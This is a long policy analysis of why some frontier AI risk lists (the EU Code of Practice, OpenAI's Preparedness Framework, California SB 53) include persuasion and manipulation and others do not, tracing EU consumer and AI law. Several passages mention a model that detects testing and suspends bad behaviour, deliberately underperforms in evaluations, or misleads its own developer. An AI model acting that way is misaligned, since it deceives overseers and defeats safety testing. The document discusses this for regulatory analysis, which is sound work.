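# Persuasion and Manipulation in Catastrophic AI Risk Lists: Why Some Include Them and Others Do Not

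## What persuasion and manipulation mean, and what a catastrophic risk list does

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that regulate them, keep lists of the catastrophic risks a developer must check for before it releases a model. The practice spread after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, the signatories promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for them and say what they would do if a model crossed one. Most of the resulting lists include biological weapons, cyberattack and models that escape human control, but only some include persuasion and manipulation.

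The split became clear between April and September 2025. On 15 April, OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped persuasion, a risk the company had tracked until then. On 10 July, the European Commission published the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which makes "harmful manipulation" one of four risks that every signatory must assess. On 29 September, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

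| Document | Date | Legal force | Does manipulation appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Company policy | No; OpenAI removed persuasion in this version |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary, but tied to the binding AI Act | Yes, as one of four specified risks |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 2024, revised 2025 | Company policy | Not in 2024; the company added a threshold in 2025 |
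| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in effect 1 January 2026 | Binding state law | No |

The column on legal force needs some explanation. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds every provider on the EU market. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act. Meta announced that it would not sign, so it has to meet the Act's requirements another way. Company policies have also gained some legal weight in California. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

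### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "persuasion" for both a public health leaflet and a con man's patter. A rule that treats the two alike will seem absurd to some people.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, starts with influence as the broadest term and divides it by the means used. Coercion moves people with incentives they cannot resist, such as a threat to their physical safety. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. Deception is a kind of manipulation in which the manipulator plants a false belief.

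In their example, a fitness coach persuades a client rationally by laying out the proven health benefits of exercise, and manipulates her by shaming her about her body. The example also extends to deception and coercion. The coach deceives her if he invents an alarming test result, and coerces her if he threatens to hurt her for skipping a session. In all four cases, the client may end up doing the same exercises.

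Definitions for AI have to fit a model's outputs, and those of El-Sayed and colleagues are more exact. They define rationally persuasive outputs as those likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to have the same effects, but they work by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition depends on what the model intends, which is useful because there is no agreed way to determine that.

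If manipulation is defined by its means, rational persuasion can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation can also end well, as when the shamed client gets fit. On many philosophical accounts she has still been wronged, because the coach failed to respect her as someone who can reason. Manipulation is therefore primarily a harm of process. Catastrophic risk lists mostly count outcomes, which is much of the reason manipulation is hard to fit onto them.

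Philosophers disagree about where manipulation starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, but few everyday tactics bypass reason completely. A looser test, which covers any non-rational influence, would count graphic smoking warnings as manipulation. An influential variant defines manipulation as hidden influence. This includes gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgment, but it excludes guilt trips and nagging, which are obvious to the target. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, as when Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. This also excludes nagging, since a teenager who pesters a parent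 for a phone tricks nobody. The third family treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. Most proponents of this view claim only that some manipulation works this way. Several philosophers have given up on finding a single defining feature and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure.

An evaluator who looks only for false statements will miss a chatbot that wears a user down with guilt, and one who looks only for hidden influence will miss open emotional blackmail. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because most real attempts to convince people mix the two. Studies that measure how far a model shifts opinion are measuring persuasion, and many do not attempt the further step of finding out how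 much of the shift came from manipulation.

The EU Code defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers, and lists persuasion among its means alongside deception and personalised targeting. Its glossary defines deception more broadly than the coach example would suggest, as any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. "Deception" therefore covers two concerns, one about misleading the public and one about misleading the developer's own staff, and a list can include the second without the first. OpenAI's list, for example, dropped persuasion but kept a research category for models that undermine their safeguards, including through deception.

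### What follows when a risk is on the list

Listing a risk commits the developer to a series of steps it could otherwise skip. The series is longest in the EU Code, and the steps for harmful manipulation show how the process works.

The signatory first writes scenarios of how its model could manipulate people at scale, either on its own or when used by someone to do so. It then runs evaluations, which may include trials with human participants and red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. It uses the results and other evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. It must also have defined measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory compares its findings with these tiers, leaving a safety margin for capabilities the tests failed to reveal and safeguards that users might bypass.

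If the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. Before release, it sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules. Afterwards it keeps monitoring and must report serious incidents within set deadlines, which are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. A manipulation case would most likely fall under the fifteen-day rule.

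The weakness is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET responds that a company must fix its tiers in advance, so it cannot quietly move them when a launch date approaches. This does constrain companies, but it doesn't help if a tier was too generous from the start. Outsiders will also find this hard to check, because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions.

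OpenAI's process is broadly similar, except that the company takes the regulator's role. For each Tracked Category (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version), staff test every covered model and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions under the oversight of a board committee. The company publishes its test results for major releases.

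SB 53 is the only binding law of the three, and it requires the least when a model is released. It applies most fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, summarise their risk assessments with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent danger to life, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, and then follow that process.

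### What happens to a risk left off

A risk left off a list can still get attention, but it has no threshold, and so no rule that a bad test result stops a release.

Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Persuasion was one of the scored categories, so a high enough result would have blocked a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from those categories, and no persuasion result could block a launch under the framework after that. The company said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These system-level mitigations act on the product and its users, and the investigations catch a problem only after someone has caused it. OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to its Research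 Categories, where it keeps developing threat models and measurements, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks, but it did not.

Omitting manipulation would have had milder consequences in the EU. Signatories must look beyond the four specified risks for others that their model might pose, and the examples they have to draw on include risks to democratic processes and public mental health. A conscientious company could therefore still have identified manipulation as a risk. But for risks outside the four, a company may replace measurable tiers with other criteria if it finds tiers unsuitable. Because the drafters named harmful manipulation as one of the four, a company cannot avoid setting measurable tiers for it by concluding that it is too vague to measure.

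In California, SB 53 imposes no duties for risks outside its definition of catastrophic risk, although other state laws may still apply to them and developers can assess them voluntarily.

### Three ways to draw a list

Whether manipulation makes it onto a list depends a good deal on what the drafters were counting.

The simplest way to build a list is to set a threshold of harm and include whatever could exceed it. California's SB 53 counts risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is far higher, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Manipulation is hard to fit to these thresholds. A campaign that swung a national election might do grave damage without injuring anyone or destroying any property, and it would work through millions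 of conversations, so it is hard to call a single incident. SB 53 also requires the harm to come about in one of the ways it lists: help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Theft by false pretense is one of those crimes, so a large enough fraud by an unsupervised model could qualify, but political manipulation could not.

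Another method starts from what a model can do. For its first framework, Google DeepMind picked out high-risk domains, traced the main paths by which a model could cause harm in each, and set thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. In 2024 those domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Persuasion is also a capability, so it fits on such a list, provided someone can measure it and say at what level it becomes dangerous. Setting that level is the harder part, because people willingly pay for persuasive coaching to lose weight or learn a skill, and the ability that makes a model good at this is largely the one that would make it good at manipulation. OpenAI combines the two methods. It names its categories by capability, but includes one only if the harm is severe on OpenAI's own scale and also plausible, measurable, new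 compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The AI Act's idea of systemic risk is based on the interests that the law protects, which include public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Manipulating voters threatens two or three of these even if nobody dies. This approach is broad, and the Code's examples of risks that signatories should consider include non-human welfare and economic security, so other conditions narrow the field. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Manipulation by a chatbot with many millions of users easily meets the last condition. The first is harder to meet, because people were manipulating one another at scale long before advanced models existed.

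## How European law came to treat manipulation as a harm

When European lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, they had been regulating manipulation by salespeople for nearly two decades, and they carried some of the wording of those earlier rules over to AI almost unchanged. That wording concerns decisions, so a trader can break the law by distorting a buyer's choice even if the buyer suffers no other harm.

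### Buyers and viewers

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires member states to ban unfair business practices toward consumers in their own law. A practice is unfair if it falls below the care and good faith that consumers can expect of a trader, and if it distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's behavior. A practice distorts behavior when it weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a choice about a purchase they would not otherwise have made.

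Most unfair practices are either misleading or aggressive. A trader misleads by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively or leaving out something the buyer needs to know. A practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to pressure her, with or without a threat of force. Authorities consider how persistent the trader was and whether he knowingly took advantage of a misfortune serious enough to cloud her judgement. They might, for example, look at an undertaker who presses an expensive coffin on a new widow. The division into misleading and aggressive practices is close to how some philosophers define manipulation, as either trickery or pressure.

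Courts usually judge a trader's practice from the standpoint of the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed and careful. Some people are easier to sway because of their age, an infirmity or credulity. If the trader could foresee that a practice would distort the choices of such a group alone, courts judge it from the standpoint of that group's average member.

Regulators can have a practice stopped without showing that anyone lost money, that the trader was careless or meant harm, or that buyers actually behaved differently. They need only show that the practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, according to the European Commission's review of the case law in its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's bans.

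The protection covers only commercial decisions, such as whether to buy a product, keep it or cancel a contract. It does not apply to campaigns that mislead voters or to ordinary advertising, including exaggeration that nobody takes literally.

The EU's 2010 directive on audiovisual media services sets a simpler rule for television, banning subliminal techniques in commercial messages. Because the directive forbids the method itself, a regulator need not show that a hidden image increased sales, which would be hard to prove given the doubts about whether such images work.

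### Citizens and platform users

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) clearly recognises that manipulation could harm more than a shopper's interests. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU. Its ministers were worried about machine-learning tools that predict people's choices and influence their emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally". They thought that whoever controlled such tools could steer social and political behaviour as well as purchases.

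The ministers described manipulation as an injury to "cognitive autonomy", a person's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. On this view, someone with a false or implanted opinion is harmed even if she never acts on it. The ministers also saw a threat to democracy, which depends on citizens who can think for themselves. They wanted governments to protect voters from manipulation and ensure that those across the political spectrum could get comparable information. They also warned of political redlining, where campaigns talk only to the people they are most likely to sway.

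The declaration encourages governments to act, including by holding public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins, but it forbids nothing and creates no offence. The ministers acknowledged that the effects of personalised algorithmic persuasion "remain underexplored", so the declaration is better evidence of what European governments feared than of what algorithms could do.

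The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 then set binding rules for online platforms. Article 25(1) bans "dark patterns", which are interface designs that mislead people or push them into actions they do not really intend. A typical example would be a cancel button hidden under several menus. The rule protects users whether or not they are buying anything. The European Commission describes the test in terms of users' genuine intentions and does not mention any loss they must have suffered. But the rule covers the design of a platform's interface, so it is a poor fit for what a chatbot argues in conversation.

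### The AI Act's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that nobody may use AI for in the EU, and two of them concern manipulation. They have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation of anyone, and a regulator has to establish four things to enforce it:

1. Someone put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
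3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The third condition uses the 2005 directive's definition of distortion but drops the reference to purchases, so it covers decisions of any kind. The European Commission names the directive as a source for interpreting this condition. The fourth condition has no counterpart in the directive.

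The Act does not define the three techniques, so the Commission supplied its own definitions. Subliminal techniques influence people without their being aware of it. Manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Although the Act uses the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A model may pick up manipulative behaviour from its training data, or develop it because people rated manipulative responses more highly during training. The Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, and it generally excludes chatbots' ordinary factual errors.

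The Commission's examples of deception also include a system that detects when someone is testing it and suspends its bad behaviour until the test ends. The ban could therefore apply to a model that deceives its overseers, provided significant harm is likely.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It drops credulity, which the 2005 directive covered, and adds poverty. The regulator does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits lonely adults would therefore have to fall under 5(1)(a).

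AI also makes the average-consumer test harder to apply, because when a system tailors its approach to each user, there may be no average recipient. The Commission still starts from the average member of the affected group, but lets authorities consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

#### What counts as significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it need not be fatal or affect more than one person. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Small harms can add up to a significant one, and harm that is tolerable for an adult may be significant for a child.

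The test also permits some conduct that many philosophers would call manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban doesn't cover the system because the users' discomfort is temporary and they end up healthier. Article 5 forbids only harmful manipulation, but the 2005 directive may protect people whom a machine manipulates for their own good if a trader is involved. A companion app that uses guilt to make people renew their subscriptions might violate the directive without violating Article 5.

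#### One case inside the ban and one outside

The Commission's example of a well-being chatbot resembles the human fitness coach described by El-Sayed and colleagues. The provider intends the chatbot to promote healthy habits, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The first condition is met because the product is on the market. The second is met because the chatbot exploits psychological weaknesses, whatever its maker intended. The third is met if users follow advice they would otherwise have ignored. A heart attack is significant harm, and the ban applies even before one happens if such harm is reasonably likely and the provider has failed to take proper precautions.

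Suppose a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users gives slanted and misleading answers about one party before an election. The first two conditions may be met, since the chatbot is on the market and misleading answers can be a deceptive technique. The third condition, that the deception can cause people to vote differently or stay at home, is harder to establish. If it moves opinion by a point or two, a regulator will struggle to tell which voters it affected. The fourth is harder still, because a changed vote does not injure the voter's body or mind or cost her money.

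The election chatbot very probably falls outside the bans. There is an argument for including it, since the Commission considers how many people are affected and accepts that physical or financial harms can be combined with wider harms to society. But the Commission also insists that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, and that authorities should read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. This leaves a serious gap for anyone worried about political manipulation, which tends to have a small effect on each of a great many people.

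The guidelines are not binding, and courts may interpret Article 5 differently, though they have had few chances to interpret it. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that authorities had announced no enforcement action on any of them and that responsibility for enforcement was spread among many national bodies.

### Banning a practice and assessing a risk

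The Act's other approach is useful for the election chatbot. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, points out that in Article 5 the legislators did the risk assessment themselves. They decided in advance that certain practices are unacceptable, and a company cannot justify one by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The penalty is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to every provider and professional user of AI, including the maker of a small companion app.

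Article 55 applies only to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The text, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that might come from developing, releasing or using them. A company breaches Article 55 by failing to look for a risk, or by finding one and doing too little about it. The article forbids no particular behaviour by the model, and a company can conclude that a risk is acceptable and go ahead, which it can never do with a banned practice.

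In practice, the ban and risk assessment overlap. Whether a manipulative chatbot falls under Article 5 depends partly on whether its provider foresaw the harm and took precautions, so a provider has to do some risk assessment to avoid the ban. The European Commission also expects companies that make general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against manipulation and forbid it in their terms of use.

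The more important difference is in the harm that each provision covers. According to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, once powerful models had attracted attention, and gave them their own test. A list of forbidden uses does not suit a chatbot with so many possible uses, so the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) names interests to protect. It requires an impact on the EU market, which can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on one of those interests.

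Two of the listed interests, fundamental rights and society as a whole, cover manipulation, although the list does not name it. The Commission justifies the Article 5 ban by pointing to human dignity, the first right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and treats individual autonomy as an essential part of dignity. If manipulation violates a fundamental right, then large-scale manipulation has a negative effect on fundamental rights, whether or not it causes casualties. Because harm to society as a whole also counts, a company assessing the election chatbot has to consider damage to the election and need not identify any voter who changed her mind.

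This definition allows manipulation to be treated as a systemic risk but does not require it. The European Commission has described systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, which would exclude small-scale manipulation. The drafters of the Code of Practice chose to name manipulation, though they could have read the definition more cautiously.

In European law, an impaired decision has been grounds for intervention since 2005, and the AI Act covers harm to society as a whole as well as to public safety. The Code could therefore include manipulation without evidence that it can cause deaths or financial losses on the scale of the American thresholds. But a risk can meet the legal definition while being far less dangerous than the others on the list, so including manipulation does not settle whether it is severe enough to belong beside biological weapons.

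### Is manipulation too vague to regulate?

Critics can object that the law is vague. In 2019 the Council of Europe's ministers called for a public debate about where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, and five years later the AI Act still did not define manipulative techniques, vulnerability or significant harm. A company that misjudges the line could be fined up to 7% of its turnover, so it may restrict its products more than the law requires, and users would lose useful advice along with the manipulation. In the United States, a law this vague would also face a free-speech challenge.

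The European Commission's distinction between persuasion and manipulation only partly answers this. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent, respectful of people's autonomy and in the interests of both sides. A regulator can check transparency, but the shared-interest test is much weaker because plenty of honest persuasion fails it. A canvasser wants your vote whether or not her party's policies are good for you, and a charity wants money that you would keep if you thought only of yourself.

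European courts have applied almost the same standard for years without settling what manipulation is, and they have made it more exact case by case. They can ask whether a practice impaired an informed decision and changed the outcome, which is a narrower question than the one philosophers ask. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that accurate information can still mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, and in 2024 that even the average consumer may have biases that impair her decisions. An annex to the 2005 directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so traders know the worst ones in advance.

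Some AI cases are clear too. The Commission contrasts a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support with one that secretly reads their mood and offers them more expensive goods when they are most likely to buy.

This reply is convincing for sales but less so for politics, where there is no purchase to examine and people disagree about what an informed choice would look like. A regulator deciding that a chatbot's argument had distorted a voter's judgement would have to say what her undistorted judgement was, and few people would trust a government to do that.

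A duty to assess avoids part of this difficulty, because no official has to rule on a particular conversation. But if the term is vague, a company can define manipulation so narrowly that its own model never meets the definition. The Code limits that freedom by including its own definition.

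## The EU Code of Practice: harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks

The Code of Practice lists the systemic risks that companies signing it must look for, which the AI Act does not. Independent experts drafted the Code at the European Commission's request. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and received hundreds of comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Manipulation is on the required list in both the first draft and the final text of July 2025, but the drafters reworded the entry, which changed what a company has to test for.

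### From six risks to four

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin, lists the draft's six systemic risks as offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, gives election interference as the draft's example of persuasion and manipulation.

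A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five by folding AI research into "loss of human oversight". It also dropped persuasion from the name of the manipulation entry, which became "large-scale, harmful manipulation". The entry covered manipulation that put fundamental rights or democratic values at risk, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns to distort public debate. The draft kept persuasion as a capability that could lead to this risk, but noted that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many of those it listed also have beneficial uses.

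The entry changed again in the final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Its name no longer includes "large-scale", and a company must now consider attempts to manipulate either large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A plan to deceive one finance minister would have been hard to fit into the December entry, but it fits the July one easily. The entry now defines manipulation by its methods and targets before adding that it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. It no longer names election interference as an example, and it adds personalised targeting, conversations of several turns, and influence that people cannot detect, which describe a chatbot better than a troll farm.

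The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, dropped discrimination, which had been on the main list in both earlier drafts. Privacy had been only a further risk to consider in the December draft. A week later, the digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. It added that one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared for information only. The draft did not tell companies to start their investigations with those rights.

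The July text made a small concession to them. When signatories look for risks beyond the four, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination and privacy, whereas the March draft had offered such risks for "potential consideration". But another change made inclusion among the four more important. The December draft required a company to set tiers for every systemic risk it identified, including a level it considered unacceptable. The final text requires tiers only for the four, so a company that discovers its model discriminates at scale may be able to avoid committing to a measurable limit.

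### What the definition covers

The glossary does not define "strategic distortion". The word "strategic" suggests that somebody, or possibly the model itself, is pursuing an aim. Article 5 of the AI Act is wider, since it does not require intent. If a government had the election chatbot tuned to give slanted answers, the distortion would be strategic. If the slant came from the training data and nobody noticed, the company could argue that the entry does not apply, though it would still have to consider the chatbot under the Code's wider examples, which include democratic processes and false content. The Code does discourage very literal readings, since signatories in doubt should interpret the list in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm.

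The entry names persuasion as well as deception, so a company can't rule out the risk just by showing that its model never lies. Accurate arguments that leave people better informed don't count as distortion on any ordinary reading, but the company has to judge the cases in between.

The entry covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so it can apply even if nobody acts on what the model led them to believe. In this respect, the Code is closer to the Council of Europe's idea of cognitive autonomy than to Article 5. Covering beliefs also makes testing easier, because measuring a change of opinion with a questionnaire is much simpler than finding out how someone voted.

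The Code sets no number for a "large population" and does not list the "high-stakes decision-makers". Ministers, judges, generals and central bankers are the obvious candidates. A manager at an AI company who decides whether a model is safe to release arguably belongs with them, so a model that misled its own developer could fall under harmful manipulation as well as loss of control. A single ordinary user does not qualify, so a companion app that uses guilt on one lonely adult is a matter for other laws. An app that does the same to several million people has surely reached a large population.

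According to the entry, the risk includes "significantly enhancing" capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, but the Code does not name a baseline for the enhancement. A company could compare its model with a human campaigner, an older chatbot or a well-written leaflet, and might reach a different answer each time. The wording is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' point from December that capabilities are not risks in themselves, since a company that read it strictly would have to treat a large enough gain in persuasive skill as part of the risk. The entries on weapons and cyberattack are more specific, because they refer to lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage such actors can do. The manipulation entry mentions no malicious actor, so it is harder to exclude a model that manipulates people without anyone asking it to.

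The Code places special emphasis on multi-turn interactions (conversations of several exchanges) and on influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably detect". Both follow the word "particularly", so neither is required, and a single message or open emotional blackmail can also qualify. Still, a company that tested only single messages would have trouble defending its results. For a chatbot, the question about detection is probably whether the user can see the purpose of the conversation. She may know that she is talking to a machine but not that a client paid for it to change her vote.

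Although the entry is called "harmful manipulation", it has no separate condition of harm like the one in Article 5. The election chatbot therefore falls under the Code if its slant is strategic, even though the Article 5 ban very probably does not cover it.

### Does manipulation meet the Code's own criteria?

Appendix 1 of the Code gives the criteria used to choose the four risks, which signatories also use to look for further risks. The criteria start from the interests that the Act's definition of systemic risk protects, then cover the nature of each risk and its possible sources. The sources include fourteen model capabilities, one of which is the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". They also include a model's tendency to use such abilities harmfully, and circumstances outside the model, such as the number of its users and how vulnerable their society is.

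The Code treats the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk as essential characteristics. Manipulation through a popular chatbot easily meets the conditions on market impact and spread. Whether it meets the third, that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can change as those models improve. If a free model from two years ago persuades people almost as well as the newest one, it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models. A campaign that needs long, well-informed conversations and careful planning is more likely to meet this condition.

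The Code adds six contributing characteristics, without any rule about how many a risk needs, and it does not score the four risks against them. For manipulation, the answers depend on the target:

| Contributing characteristic | Large populations | High-stakes decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capability | Uncertain | More likely, because the task takes expertise and planning |
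| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | Hardly |
| Can happen faster than anyone can respond | Sometimes, as in the last days of an election campaign | Yes; one conversation might be enough |
| Can set off other risks | Possibly, through the policies that voters choose | Yes, if the decision concerns weapons or infrastructure |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Opinions can change back, but election results usually stand | Depends on the decision |
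| A few actors can do disproportionate damage | Yes | Yes |

Manipulation looks weakest beside a pathogen or an attack on a power grid when they are compared on speed and reversibility. Public opinion usually moves slowly, which gives journalists, rival parties and the developer time to notice, and a belief is easier to correct than an infection. But the Code's test of reversibility is whether the risk creates persistent changes that take extraordinary effort to undo, and a short-lived belief can lead to such a change. A voter who regrets her choice a month later still has to live with the government, and an official who approves a strike because of a fabricated briefing cannot undo it. Adding decision-makers to the entry considerably strengthened the case for listing manipulation, because they can make irreversible decisions while the influence lasts.

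Discrimination fits the same six characteristics fairly well. It grows with a model's reach, and the drafters noted in December that one model can pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. Wrongful refusals of jobs or loans may also be hard to put right. But discrimination fits poorly with the essential requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities, because a less capable model can discriminate as badly as a more capable one. In December the drafters had attributed the risk to models' propensities, meaning their tendencies to behave in certain ways. This mismatch is probably the best legal reason for taking discrimination off the list, though it has to be inferred. When the European Commission published the final text, the chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without explaining this decision.

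The same reasoning could be used to argue against including manipulation. In that statement, the chairs asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission agrees, manipulation's place on the list will depend on whether more capable models are more persuasive, and by how much.

The December draft also contained practical tests that do not appear in the final criteria. The drafters considered whether major international reports recognised a risk, whether a developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that such an assessment was possible. Manipulation did well on the last test because OpenAI was then still scoring its models for persuasion. The drafters also allowed for risks that a developer can assess but may be unable to mitigate. Manipulation fits that description fairly well, since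 much of the damage would occur on social networks and messaging apps that the developer does not run.

### One model, from scenario to report

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a chatbot that speaks aloud and remembers earlier conversations. It must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before the launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. For manipulation, the framework must include the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

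Next, the company writes scenarios. In one, a party's consultants use the chatbot to talk to several hundred thousand undecided voters in the two weeks before an election, fitting the argument to what each voter has said before. In another, a lobbyist uses it to impersonate a trusted colleague in calls to a minister's adviser. The company also has to gather evidence from sources other than its own model, such as past incidents, other companies' products or interviews with members of the public.

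The evaluation must bring out the model's full capabilities. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and reproduce the conditions in which it will run, including any memory or voice features. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Manipulation is harder to test safely than most of the other risks. A laboratory can test a model's knowledge of pathogens without exposing anyone to one, but the most realistic test of manipulation is to manipulate people. A company that wants to protect its volunteers will use milder topics or simulated users, and its results will be weaker evidence about real campaigns.

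Outside evaluators have to run tests too, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. The company also needs no outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This exemption applies if the company foresees no materially different scenarios, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody ever assessed it for manipulation. The company must know the old model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but for manipulation it may lack such grounds simply because nobody looked.

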